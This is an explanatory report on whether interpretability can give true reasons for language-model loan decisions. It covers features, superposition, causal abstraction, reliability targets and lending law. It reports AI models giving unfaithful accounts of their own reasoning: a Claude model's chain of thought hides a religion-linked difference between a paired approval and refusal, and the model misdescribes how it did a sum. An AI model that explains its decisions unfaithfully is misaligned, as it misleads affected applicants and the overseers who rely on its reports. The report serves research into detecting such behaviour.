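# Explaining the decisions of large AI models for high-stakes use: interpretability compared with current controls

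## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computation inside a trained model to explain its outputs. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text. Firms are considering these models for decisions in which a mistake can make someone lose a house or a job. Even when the model's answer is right, somebody often has to be able to give the reason for it and know that the reason is the true one.

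Suppose a bank uses a language model to recommend approving or refusing one million loan applications a year, and the model recommends refusing a particular applicant. The bank must tell her why and make sure that the reason is acceptable, such as too much debt for her income, rather than unacceptable, such as her religion. The bank would have little reason to use a language model for figures alone, because such models usually do worse than established credit-scoring methods on tables of numbers (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*). Language models are attractive because they can use free text, such as a letter explaining a missed payment, but free text also brings in details that should play no part in the decision.

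The easiest way to get a reason for a model's decision is to read the reasoning it writes before its answer, called its "chain of thought". Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how far that works on a task close to the bank's, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In one pair, the applications differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the company Anthropic, approved one and rejected the other. Neither piece of reasoning gave religion as a factor, and each looks like an ordinary credit decision when read alone. Both centred on the same debt-to-income ratio, which was described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the approval.

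### How a language model reaches an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and produces one more, then takes in the longer sequence and produces the next. To produce each token, the model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the open Google model that is the main subject of Tripathy and Buckmann's study, has 48. At each layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of component that do the computing. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of simple units called neurons.

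Tripathy and Buckmann, two researchers at the Bank of England who write for themselves and not for the Bank, show how a loan decision comes out at the far end. Their study is still a preliminary draft, but this part of it is plain mechanics. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and normally picks its next token from among the high scorers. They blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The decision is then

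approve if logit(A) > logit(B), otherwise deny,

and the margin logit(A) − logit(B) measures how far the application was from going the other way. Both scores come from the activation at the last token of the prompt. By that point attention has brought together there what the model took from the income, the credit score, the applicant's name and everything else in the file.

So the full list of multiplications and additions that led to the two scores is a complete answer to the applicant's question, but nobody could read it, and no line in it is labeled "debt".

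Ordinary software does not have this problem. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The model's procedures result from that adjustment, so the bank's engineers would find no rule in the code for refusing the applicant.

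Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a procedure that nobody designed. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two paths in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that gets the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This is a single simple sum, and the wrong account did no harm, but it shows the same gap as the loan pair between how a model explains an answer and how it produces one. A model learns to explain from explanations that people have written, and it learns to produce answers by other means.

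### Features and superposition

The reasons for a language model's decision can seldom be found neuron by neuron, because a single neuron seldom stands for a single concept such as debt or income. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Other neurons were also hard to interpret. One of the researchers, without knowing which items were neurons, scored a sample of them for how well a person could make sense of them, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it stood for.

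The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations and keeps those directions almost at right angles to each other. In their simplest case, a network had five concepts to store in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important concepts when all five were present most of the time, but more than two when the concepts were rare. Storing extra concepts causes interference, because the presence of one concept also looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. This matters little if the neighbours rarely appear together. For example, "collateral" and "simmer" can share neurons without much harm to either because they rarely appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues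 said they did not know how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

A direction in the activations that stands for a concept people can recognise is a feature. If activations are made up of features, it should be possible to take them apart again, and Bricken and colleagues write the idea as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this particular text, and b is a fixed offset. For any given text nearly all the f's should be zero. The tool that finds the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. People then label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. On the same scale on which the median neuron scored 0, the samples from features had a median of 12. For the bank, the hope is that a few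 thousand unlabelled numbers become a short list on which "high debt relative to income" stands near the top.

The method works on models of commercial size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in May 2024), Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, so 34 million would be a small fraction of them.

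The list of features can omit information that affects a model's decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, typically Black in one version and typically White in the other, and measured the average difference between the two sets of activations. The difference grew from layer to layer until just before the end. They then added it, multiplied by up to forty, to the activations of 32 approved applications with White-associated names, a technique called steering. When they did this in certain middle layers, almost all the approvals became refusals. Yet they found no feature for race using sparse autoencoders at four layers, so a bank that relied on the list of features would have concluded that the model held no information about race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about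 16,000 features each, may have been too small.

### The claim that large-scale reasons are enough

No one is close to a full account of such a model, so the case for using interpretability in high-stakes work rests on the weaker claim that it can show the large-scale reasons for an output without accounting for every component. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when given a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation leaves out nearly everything the model computed, but it correctly predicted the effect of changing the middle step. They got satisfying insight of this kind on about a quarter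 of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

Amodei writes that models are kept out of much high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because their developers cannot fully set the limits on what the models do, and a small number of mistakes could do great harm. Laws that require an explanation for a decision can also rule models out, as in mortgage lending. He does not think filters are enough, because there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into forbidden output, and developers can only learn that a trick works by coming across it. Seeing inside the model might let them block such tricks systematically. He is mainly worried about weapons here, and the argument applies only partly to loan decisions, since a model that refuses a loan for a bad reason may not produce any forbidden words for a filter to catch.

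He also holds that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance lets developers find and diagnose more problems. That is persuasive for a developer, who benefits from each fault found, but less persuasive for the bank. If a method explains a quarter of refusals well, the other three quarters of refused applicants are no better off, and the bank may not know which explanations are the good ones.

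In a footnote, Amodei lists systems that people understand, and sometimes control, at the level of principles but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. He uses them to explain what a grown system is, not to prove that principles are enough for a lending decision, and the snowflake suggests why they might not be. The physics of ice explains why snowflakes have six arms, but not why a particular snowflake has a broken branch. A refused applicant is likewise asking about one particular decision.

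Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest, since Anthropic plans to use interpretability to win business in industries that place a high value on explanations. But Anthropic is not alone in retreating from the goal of complete understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to work it can check on current models against concrete safety goals.

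### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Can anyone explain what the model does?" may mean at least three things. An applicant to a bank wants to know why the model refused her. The bank's risk department wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. Whoever sends out the letters needs to know whether this particular output may be sent.

For a single decision, the main tools are attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed, and newer methods that translate activations into sentences, together with counterfactual tests, in which someone changes the supposed cause and sees whether the decision changes. (Some writers keep the word "explainability" for accounts of single decisions and "interpretability" for the model as a whole, as TechTarget's *Interpretability vs explainability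 in AI and machine learning* does, but the research on language models mostly uses "interpretability" for both.)

Researchers study a model's general tendencies by running many matched cases and comparing the results. They test their methods in auditing games, where investigators look for a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across their 2,500 applications. The result is statistically solid, and at the bank's volume the difference would come to 37,000 approvals, but it does not identify which ones.

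Similar approval rates across groups can also hide individual decisions that depend on the applicant's name. In Tripathy and Buckmann's 1,500 pairs, Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision changed with the name in 22 pairs, but 12 changed in one direction and 10 in the other, so the averages barely differed. In each of those pairs, the refused applicant would have got the loan under the other name. These may well have been borderline applications that any small change of wording would have tipped, and the study does not show that race tipped them. Still, at the same rate, a million applications would produce nearly 15,000 decisions that could not be fully explained without mentioning the applicant's name, even if the bank's fairness statistics showed no problem.

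Output filters and probes check whether an output is allowed. Output filters are separate classifiers that read the text and block what they classify as forbidden. Probes are small classifiers that read the activations and detect whether one named condition holds. A filter can do this job well without showing the reasons for a decision. Both pieces of reasoning in the religion example would pass a filter, since each discusses a debt-to-income ratio in ordinary credit terms. Finding the true reason also doesn't settle whether the bank may act on it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, and they found that one hiring model favored candidates with better Spanish. Whether that is a fault or what the employer wants depends on the job, so a person who knows the job has to judge.

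## How reliable the evidence must be for high-stakes use

Calling a use "high-stakes" means that mistakes have serious consequences, but it doesn't specify how many are acceptable. Someone has to define a failure, choose what to count failures against, such as hours or decisions, and set a limit. That limit, the highest acceptable failure rate, is the required reliability. For the bank, suppose a failure is a decision that rests on a forbidden reason, such as the applicant's religion, and that this happens in 100 of its million decisions a year, or 1 in 10,000. Lending has no agreed limit to compare that rate with, but aviation and industrial safety have had such limits for decades.

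### Failure rates in aviation and industry

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, grades failures of aircraft systems by their effects. Its current guidance for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a limit on the average rate of each grade of failure. A major failure, which may injure passengers, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million flight hours for a hazardous failure, which may kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft. A failure that rare is not expected to occur even once in the working life of all the aircraft of that type.

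The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an allowed accident rate among the failures that could cause an accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the starting point is less than one accident per ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The bank could do the same calculation. If it will tolerate ten decisions a year that rest on a forbidden reason, its required reliability is 1 in 100,000 decisions, and if there are ten forbidden grounds, each is allowed 1 in a million. The bank must choose the limit of ten decisions a year by judging how much harm is acceptable, because engineering can't determine it.

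Outside aviation, the best-known scale is in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe. Its publisher is the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) defined four safety integrity levels, each with two rates:

| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
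| 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an event that requires the safety system to act, such as pressure in a tank getting so high that a valve must open. The per-demand column is for systems that face at most one demand a year, according to a data sheet from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The hourly column is for systems that face more.

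These units matter because the valve and the bank's model are used at very different rates. A valve that faces one demand a year and fails 1 time in 10,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years. The bank's model makes a million decisions a year, so at 1 failure in 10,000 decisions it fails 100 times a year. Aviation's hourly figure would be too strict for the bank. A million decisions a year is about 114 an hour, so one failure per billion hours would allow one bad decision in about 114 billion.

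None of these rates binds the bank, and a wrongly refused loan is less serious than a plane crash. IEC leaves each industry to choose the level it needs. But the second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) contains two cautions that apply here. Nobody may claim better than 1 failure in 100,000 demands, or one per billion hours, for a single system, because that is roughly the best that complex systems can achieve. And the probability of "systematic" failures, which come from faults in the design rather than from parts wearing out, cannot in general be quantified. A language model's reliance on religion would be a systematic failure, because it is present from the end of training and can appear without anything breaking.

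The IEC standard deals with this by letting a manufacturer claim the target rate if it has followed all the practices prescribed for that level. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, found it astonishing that the standard's users still had not agreed on what following those practices proves (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). The paper briefly revisits an argument they had made two decades earlier about what testing can establish.

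### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the bank checks n decisions and finds no forbidden reason in any of them. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the bank can rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

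Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or eleven days of applications, to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A claim of less than 1 in a billion would require about three billion such trials, or 3,000 years of applications. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 47,000 trials to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

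The rule holds only if the test applications resemble the real ones, the model does not change afterwards, and someone can recognise a failure. The last condition is the hardest for the bank to meet. Running 30,000 applications through a language model is cheap, but a decision that rests on religion can look exactly like one that rests on debt, as it did in the pair from Arcuschin and colleagues. The bank can test for religion by changing that one detail and running the application again, but it can't do this for a forbidden influence that nobody has thought of. If it relies on an explanation method to find the reason for each decision, a clean record covers only the kinds of failure that the method can detect.

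Even with a perfect judge of every answer, testing would take too long to show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

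Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improving record. Using data from six programs, and assuming the trend would continue for as long as needed, they found that exposing the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Alternatively, several teams can write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but experiments had cast doubt on that, and nobody can check independence at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

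Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also considered arguments from good engineering practice and from combining different kinds of evidence. Combining evidence helped, but for some real applications it still fell several orders of magnitude short of the required dependability. They thought society should then do without the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a lower requirement as a political decision about risk.

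Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. The bank's lending model is closer to this than to an autopilot, since the bank can run test applications all night without waiting for applicants. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only about 16 months of testing. And 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in a million is a much easier target than 1 in a billion. But Butler and Finelli added that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that, with cheap computing, the main doubt was no longer the number of tests but whether testers could trust the test setup and whatever judges the answers. Nearly all the doubt about the bank's tests is also about the setup and the judging.

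Other specialists are less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one case that matters, though probably not in all. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, points out that the software need not be the only protection, because safeguards outside it can stop a fault from doing harm. Neither argument contradicts the arithmetic. Bishop's point is more useful to the bank, which can add a check on the model's recommendation before the letter goes to the applicant.

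### What evidence from inside could add

All of this testing is done without looking inside the system. For simple aircraft systems, the FAA also accepts direct inspection, provided it can characterise the system's behaviour completely. For complex systems, where exhaustive tests are impossible or impractical, it accepts development assurance, in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it. A language model has too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, and training produces no design that engineers could check against a list of requirements. Anyone who wants to inspect the mechanism has to examine the finished model.

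A successful inspection would support a different kind of claim from a test record. Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence that a fault is absent as evidence for a "probability of perfection", meaning the chance that the system has no such fault at all, rather than for any particular failure rate. A small calculation shows what this might be worth. Suppose that looking inside the model gives the bank a 90% probability that religion has no influence on its decisions, and that if religion does have an influence, it decides 1 case in 10,000. The bank then runs 10,000 trials and finds no failure. A faulty model would pass that test with probability (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the probability that the model is faulty falls from 10% to

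(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 4%

The bank is now about 96% sure, after a third of the trials that the rule of three asks for. (Strictly, this is a probability about the model, while the 95% in the rule of three describes how often the method goes wrong.)

The weak point in the calculation is the 90% it starts from. If inspection could justify starting at 95%, the bank would be 95% sure without running any trials, so the conclusion can only be as reliable as the inspection. It is not clear that current tools justify either figure. Tripathy and Buckmann searched for a race feature and found none, but someone who took that as proof that the model had no such feature would have started the calculation with a badly wrong number.

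Evidence from inside the model can also help check decisions one at a time, which does not require proving anything about the model as a whole. Suppose a model makes a million decisions a year and 100 of them are bad. If a check catches 95 of the bad decisions, 5 reach applicants, and the failure rate drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. To find those 95, the check has to sort through all million decisions.

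### Rare faults and false alarms

The difficulty with such a check is its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the decisions that rest on a forbidden reason and has a false positive rate of 1%. These figures are invented, though researchers have measured the rates of real filters and probes. If 100 out of a million decisions rest on a forbidden reason, the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 sound decisions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%.

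With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the detector raises about 500 false alarms, and 95 of its 595 alarms are right, or 16%. In general, if b is the share of decisions that are bad, s the share of bad decisions the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is very small, the false positive rate, f, matters far more than the share caught, s. Raising s from 95% to 100% would add five correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, close to the rate of the fault.

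A detector whose alarms are right less than 1% of the time can still be worth having. The 10,094 decisions it flags include 95 bad ones, whereas staff who reviewed the same number at random would expect to find one. Its value depends on how long each review takes and what the reviewer can find out. At half an hour each, 10,094 reviews would take about 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people, while 595 would take about 300 hours. But a reviewer who has only the model's written reasoning may be unable to tell the 95 bad decisions from the rest, however long she spends.

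A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the bank runs every flagged decision through a second detector with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. About 90 bad decisions and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the alarms would be right. But it is hard to build detectors whose mistakes are unrelated. Under IEC's 1997 draft, engineers may treat two safety systems as independent only if they use totally different approaches and share no parts whose failure could disable both. Two detectors that read the same activations would have trouble meeting that condition, since anything missing from the activations, or hidden in them, would affect both.

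The bank also has to measure the detector's error rates. By the rule of three, to show that the detector misses fewer than 5% of bad decisions, the bank needs about 60 known bad decisions, and the detector must catch them all. If 1 in 10,000 decisions is bad, collecting 60 would mean establishing the true reason for about 600,000 real decisions. Researchers therefore plant faults, as in auditing games, so that they know the right answer. But they have to assume that a detector that finds planted faults will also find those that arise on their own.

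### What the law requires

No law sets a maximum error rate for explanations of loan decisions. Several do determine what the bank owes the applicant and how soon.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or a score that was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

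This suits a high-level explanation rather well, because the applicant is entitled to a short, true list of factors, not to an account of the model's computation. But the list has to be true for every refusal. If the bank refuses 300,000 of its million applicants a year and its method names the wrong principal reason for 1% of them, 3,000 people get a false letter. The same act forbids lenders to discriminate on religion, so a letter that cites debt when religion tipped the decision would itself break the act and also hide illegal discrimination.

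Bank supervisors have for now left generative AI out of their main guidance on models. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explained in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance covers the development, validation and monitoring of models but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The regulators said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

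The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents that the overhaul eliminated, including the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, which banks had relied on heavily, and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the new guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Oddly, the new guidance covers a bank's old statistical scorecard but not the language model that replaces it, though Regulation B applies to both.

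European law requires more explanation of how the decision was made. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, normally within a month. The bank's model only recommends, but the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that this right entitled her to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to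 the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is convenient for the bank, which can change the applicant's debt and run the model again without looking inside it. But a borderline decision may have several true explanations of this kind. A refused applicant might have got the loan if she had slightly less debt, and also if she had a different religion. If the bank tested only the debt, its explanation would be true but would omit the effect of her religion, which she most needed to know about.

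The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the company that provides the system to make it transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Under Article 86, if a decision significantly harms someone, they have the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the bank of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right.

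Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers Article 13. Its effect on Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in another chapter of the Act. But Article 86 only covers systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so in practice the bank probably has until December 2027 to comply with it too. The data protection rules in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already apply.

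### Five measures

The bank needs true reasons for its letters and a workable way to catch forbidden ones, and a method can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. Correct explanations are also not enough if, like those of Lindsey and colleagues, they cover only about a quarter of cases. It therefore takes five separate measures to judge a method:

| Measure | Definition | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
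| Faithfulness | Share of explanations that name what in fact drove the decision | At 99%, 3,000 false letters among 300,000 refusals |
| Coverage of decisions | Share of decisions for which the method gives a usable explanation | At 25%, 225,000 refusals without a reason |
| Missed cases | Share of bad decisions that the method fails to flag | At 5%, 5 of the 100 bad decisions each year |
| False alarms | Share of sound decisions that the method wrongly flags | At 0.05%, about 500 needless reviews a year; at 1%, about 10,000 |
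| Time and cost | Delay and labour for each decision | An answer within about a month, for every refusal |

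## What makes an explanation high-level, and when it is enough

A refusal letter that gives "too much debt for your income" as the reason leaves out nearly everything the bank's model computed. To measure the letter's faithfulness, the bank needs a way to decide whether such a short explanation is true of such a large computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method, which is to write down a small causal model with a few named variables and then check that the network behaves like the small model even when someone changes the network's activations.

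Such a small model simplifies the network in three ways. It leaves out some of the network's variables, merges each group of related ones into a single variable, and merges the values of the variables that remain. For example, an explanation of a refusal might leave out the activations for the applicant's phone number, treat hundreds of numbers as one variable called "debt", and reduce every possible amount of debt to "acceptable" or "too high".

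A coarser explanation can also be a better one. Geiger and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, a letter that gives a debt of exactly $41,250 as the reason for refusal misleads the applicant if the model would refuse her for any debt above $30,000.

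### Testing a small model against the network

Suppose the bank's small model has two variables, "enough income" and "too much debt", and approves anyone with the first but not the second. It may match the network's decisions on every application and still be wrong about how the network reaches them. Researchers therefore test it with an interchange intervention, which takes a value from one run and puts it into another.

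Suppose Anna has enough income and little debt, while Ben has too much debt. In the small model, a researcher keeps Anna's income but replaces her debt with Ben's, which changes her approval to a refusal. To do the same in the network, the researcher runs Ben's application and records the activations that supposedly stand for debt. She then runs Anna's application, overwrites those activations with Ben's, and lets the run continue. If the network's output for Anna changes to a refusal, it matches the small model's on this swap.

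Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general requirement, which in slightly simpler notation is

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, i is a change to its activations, H is the small model, and ω(i) is the matching change to H. The function τ translates the state of the network into values of the small model's variables. If the two sides are equal for every change under consideration, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network.

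Large networks rarely match a small model exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the small model give the same output. The table shows this calculation for swaps of the debt variable. The last column covers the case where a researcher has picked the wrong activations, so overwriting them doesn't change the network's original decision.

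| Applicant | Small model, given low debt | Small model, given high debt | Network, wrong activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough income, low debt | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Enough income, high debt | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Too little income, low debt | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Too little income, high debt | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The network matches the small model in six of the eight cases, so activations unrelated to debt score 75%. These activations score zero if the researcher counts only the two swaps that should change the decision. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the score of irrelevant activations for comparison.

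Checking every swap is feasible only for very small problems. Geiger and colleagues built a network of 34 neurons by hand to compare two pairs of shapes and output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three shapes in four positions give just 81 possible inputs, but fully checking the two intermediate variables together takes 81³, or 531,441, swaps. Loan applications contain free text, so the bank can only test a sample.

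The bank also has to choose how to grade the sample. If the network departs from the small model in 1 swap out of 10,000, the average agreement is 99.99%. But if religion decided the outcome in all of those departures, the same rate in real use would produce the 100 bad decisions a year that the bank is trying to find. Some researchers grade by the worst mismatch instead of the average. Geiger and colleagues leave the measure open because it should depend on the use, and some inputs may need a perfectly faithful account for safety while others matter less.

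### The full inventory and the partial account

People hope for two different things from interpretability. One is a full inventory, in which researchers list every feature in the model, find nothing dangerous, and conclude that it is safe. The other is a partial account that answers one question well, such as why the model rejected a particular applicant.

Amodei leans towards the inventory. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he hopes it could help to set bounds on the errors a model can make. But he concedes that there is still a gap between having a complete list of concepts and circuits and using it. His long-run aim is a checkup with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", which is more modest than a guarantee.

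The inventory is attractive because it could support a claim of the form "the model never does X". If the bank had a complete list of everything that can influence a decision, and religion was not on it and could not be pieced together from what was, then no applicant could be refused because of her religion. A partial account can't support such a claim. It may show that debt led to one refusal, but religion could still lead to refusal by a separate route in another case, or even in the same one.

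An inventory that could support a claim of "never" would be very hard to produce. The list would have to be complete, which by Amodei's estimate could mean a billion entries or more, and every label would have to be right. It would also have to account for combinations, because features that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, "surname", "home district" and "dietary requirements" might together amount to "religion". A billion features form about 500 quadrillion pairs, and larger groups would add more combinations.

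However, a guarantee doesn't strictly require a long list of features. Suppose the bank could prove that its two-variable model gives the same decision as the network on every possible application. Religion could then never change a decision, even though the account mentions only income and debt. The guarantee requires the account to hold for every input. Listing every feature is one way to try to show that it does, but testing a sample of applications can't establish it.

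### Several accounts can fit the same network

If two researchers find different small models that both pass the swap test, it is unclear which model the reason in the letter should come from. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how common this can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for the parts that could compute XOR.

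Eighty-five sub-networks each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and the neurons of each one could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps gave the right results. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by the sub-network method from 38 to 910,000.

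These are toy networks, and there is some evidence that networks trained to do more have fewer possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four tasks, and language models perform far more than that. But the team also found 3,209 working sub-networks in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who claims the problem goes away in large models has to show why.

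Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model.

The pragmatic reply works for the bank's letters if the competing accounts agree about what would change the decision. One account might be that the network divides debt by income, and another that it subtracts repayments from income and checks what is left. If both imply that this applicant would have got the loan with $10,000 less debt, it makes no difference to her which one is right. If one account attributes the refusal to debt and another to religion, they imply different results when only her religion changes, and the bank can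 test this by rerunning her application with that one change.

The reply is weaker when the bank wants to rely on an account for future decisions. XOR has only four possible inputs, so accounts that agree on all four can never disagree. Two accounts of a lending model might agree on every application the bank has tried and disagree on one that arrives next year. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where each variable is represented, so the two accounts may also place the same concept in different parts of the network. That would matter if the bank wanted to probe the variable or remove it.

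### Flexible mappings can fit almost anything

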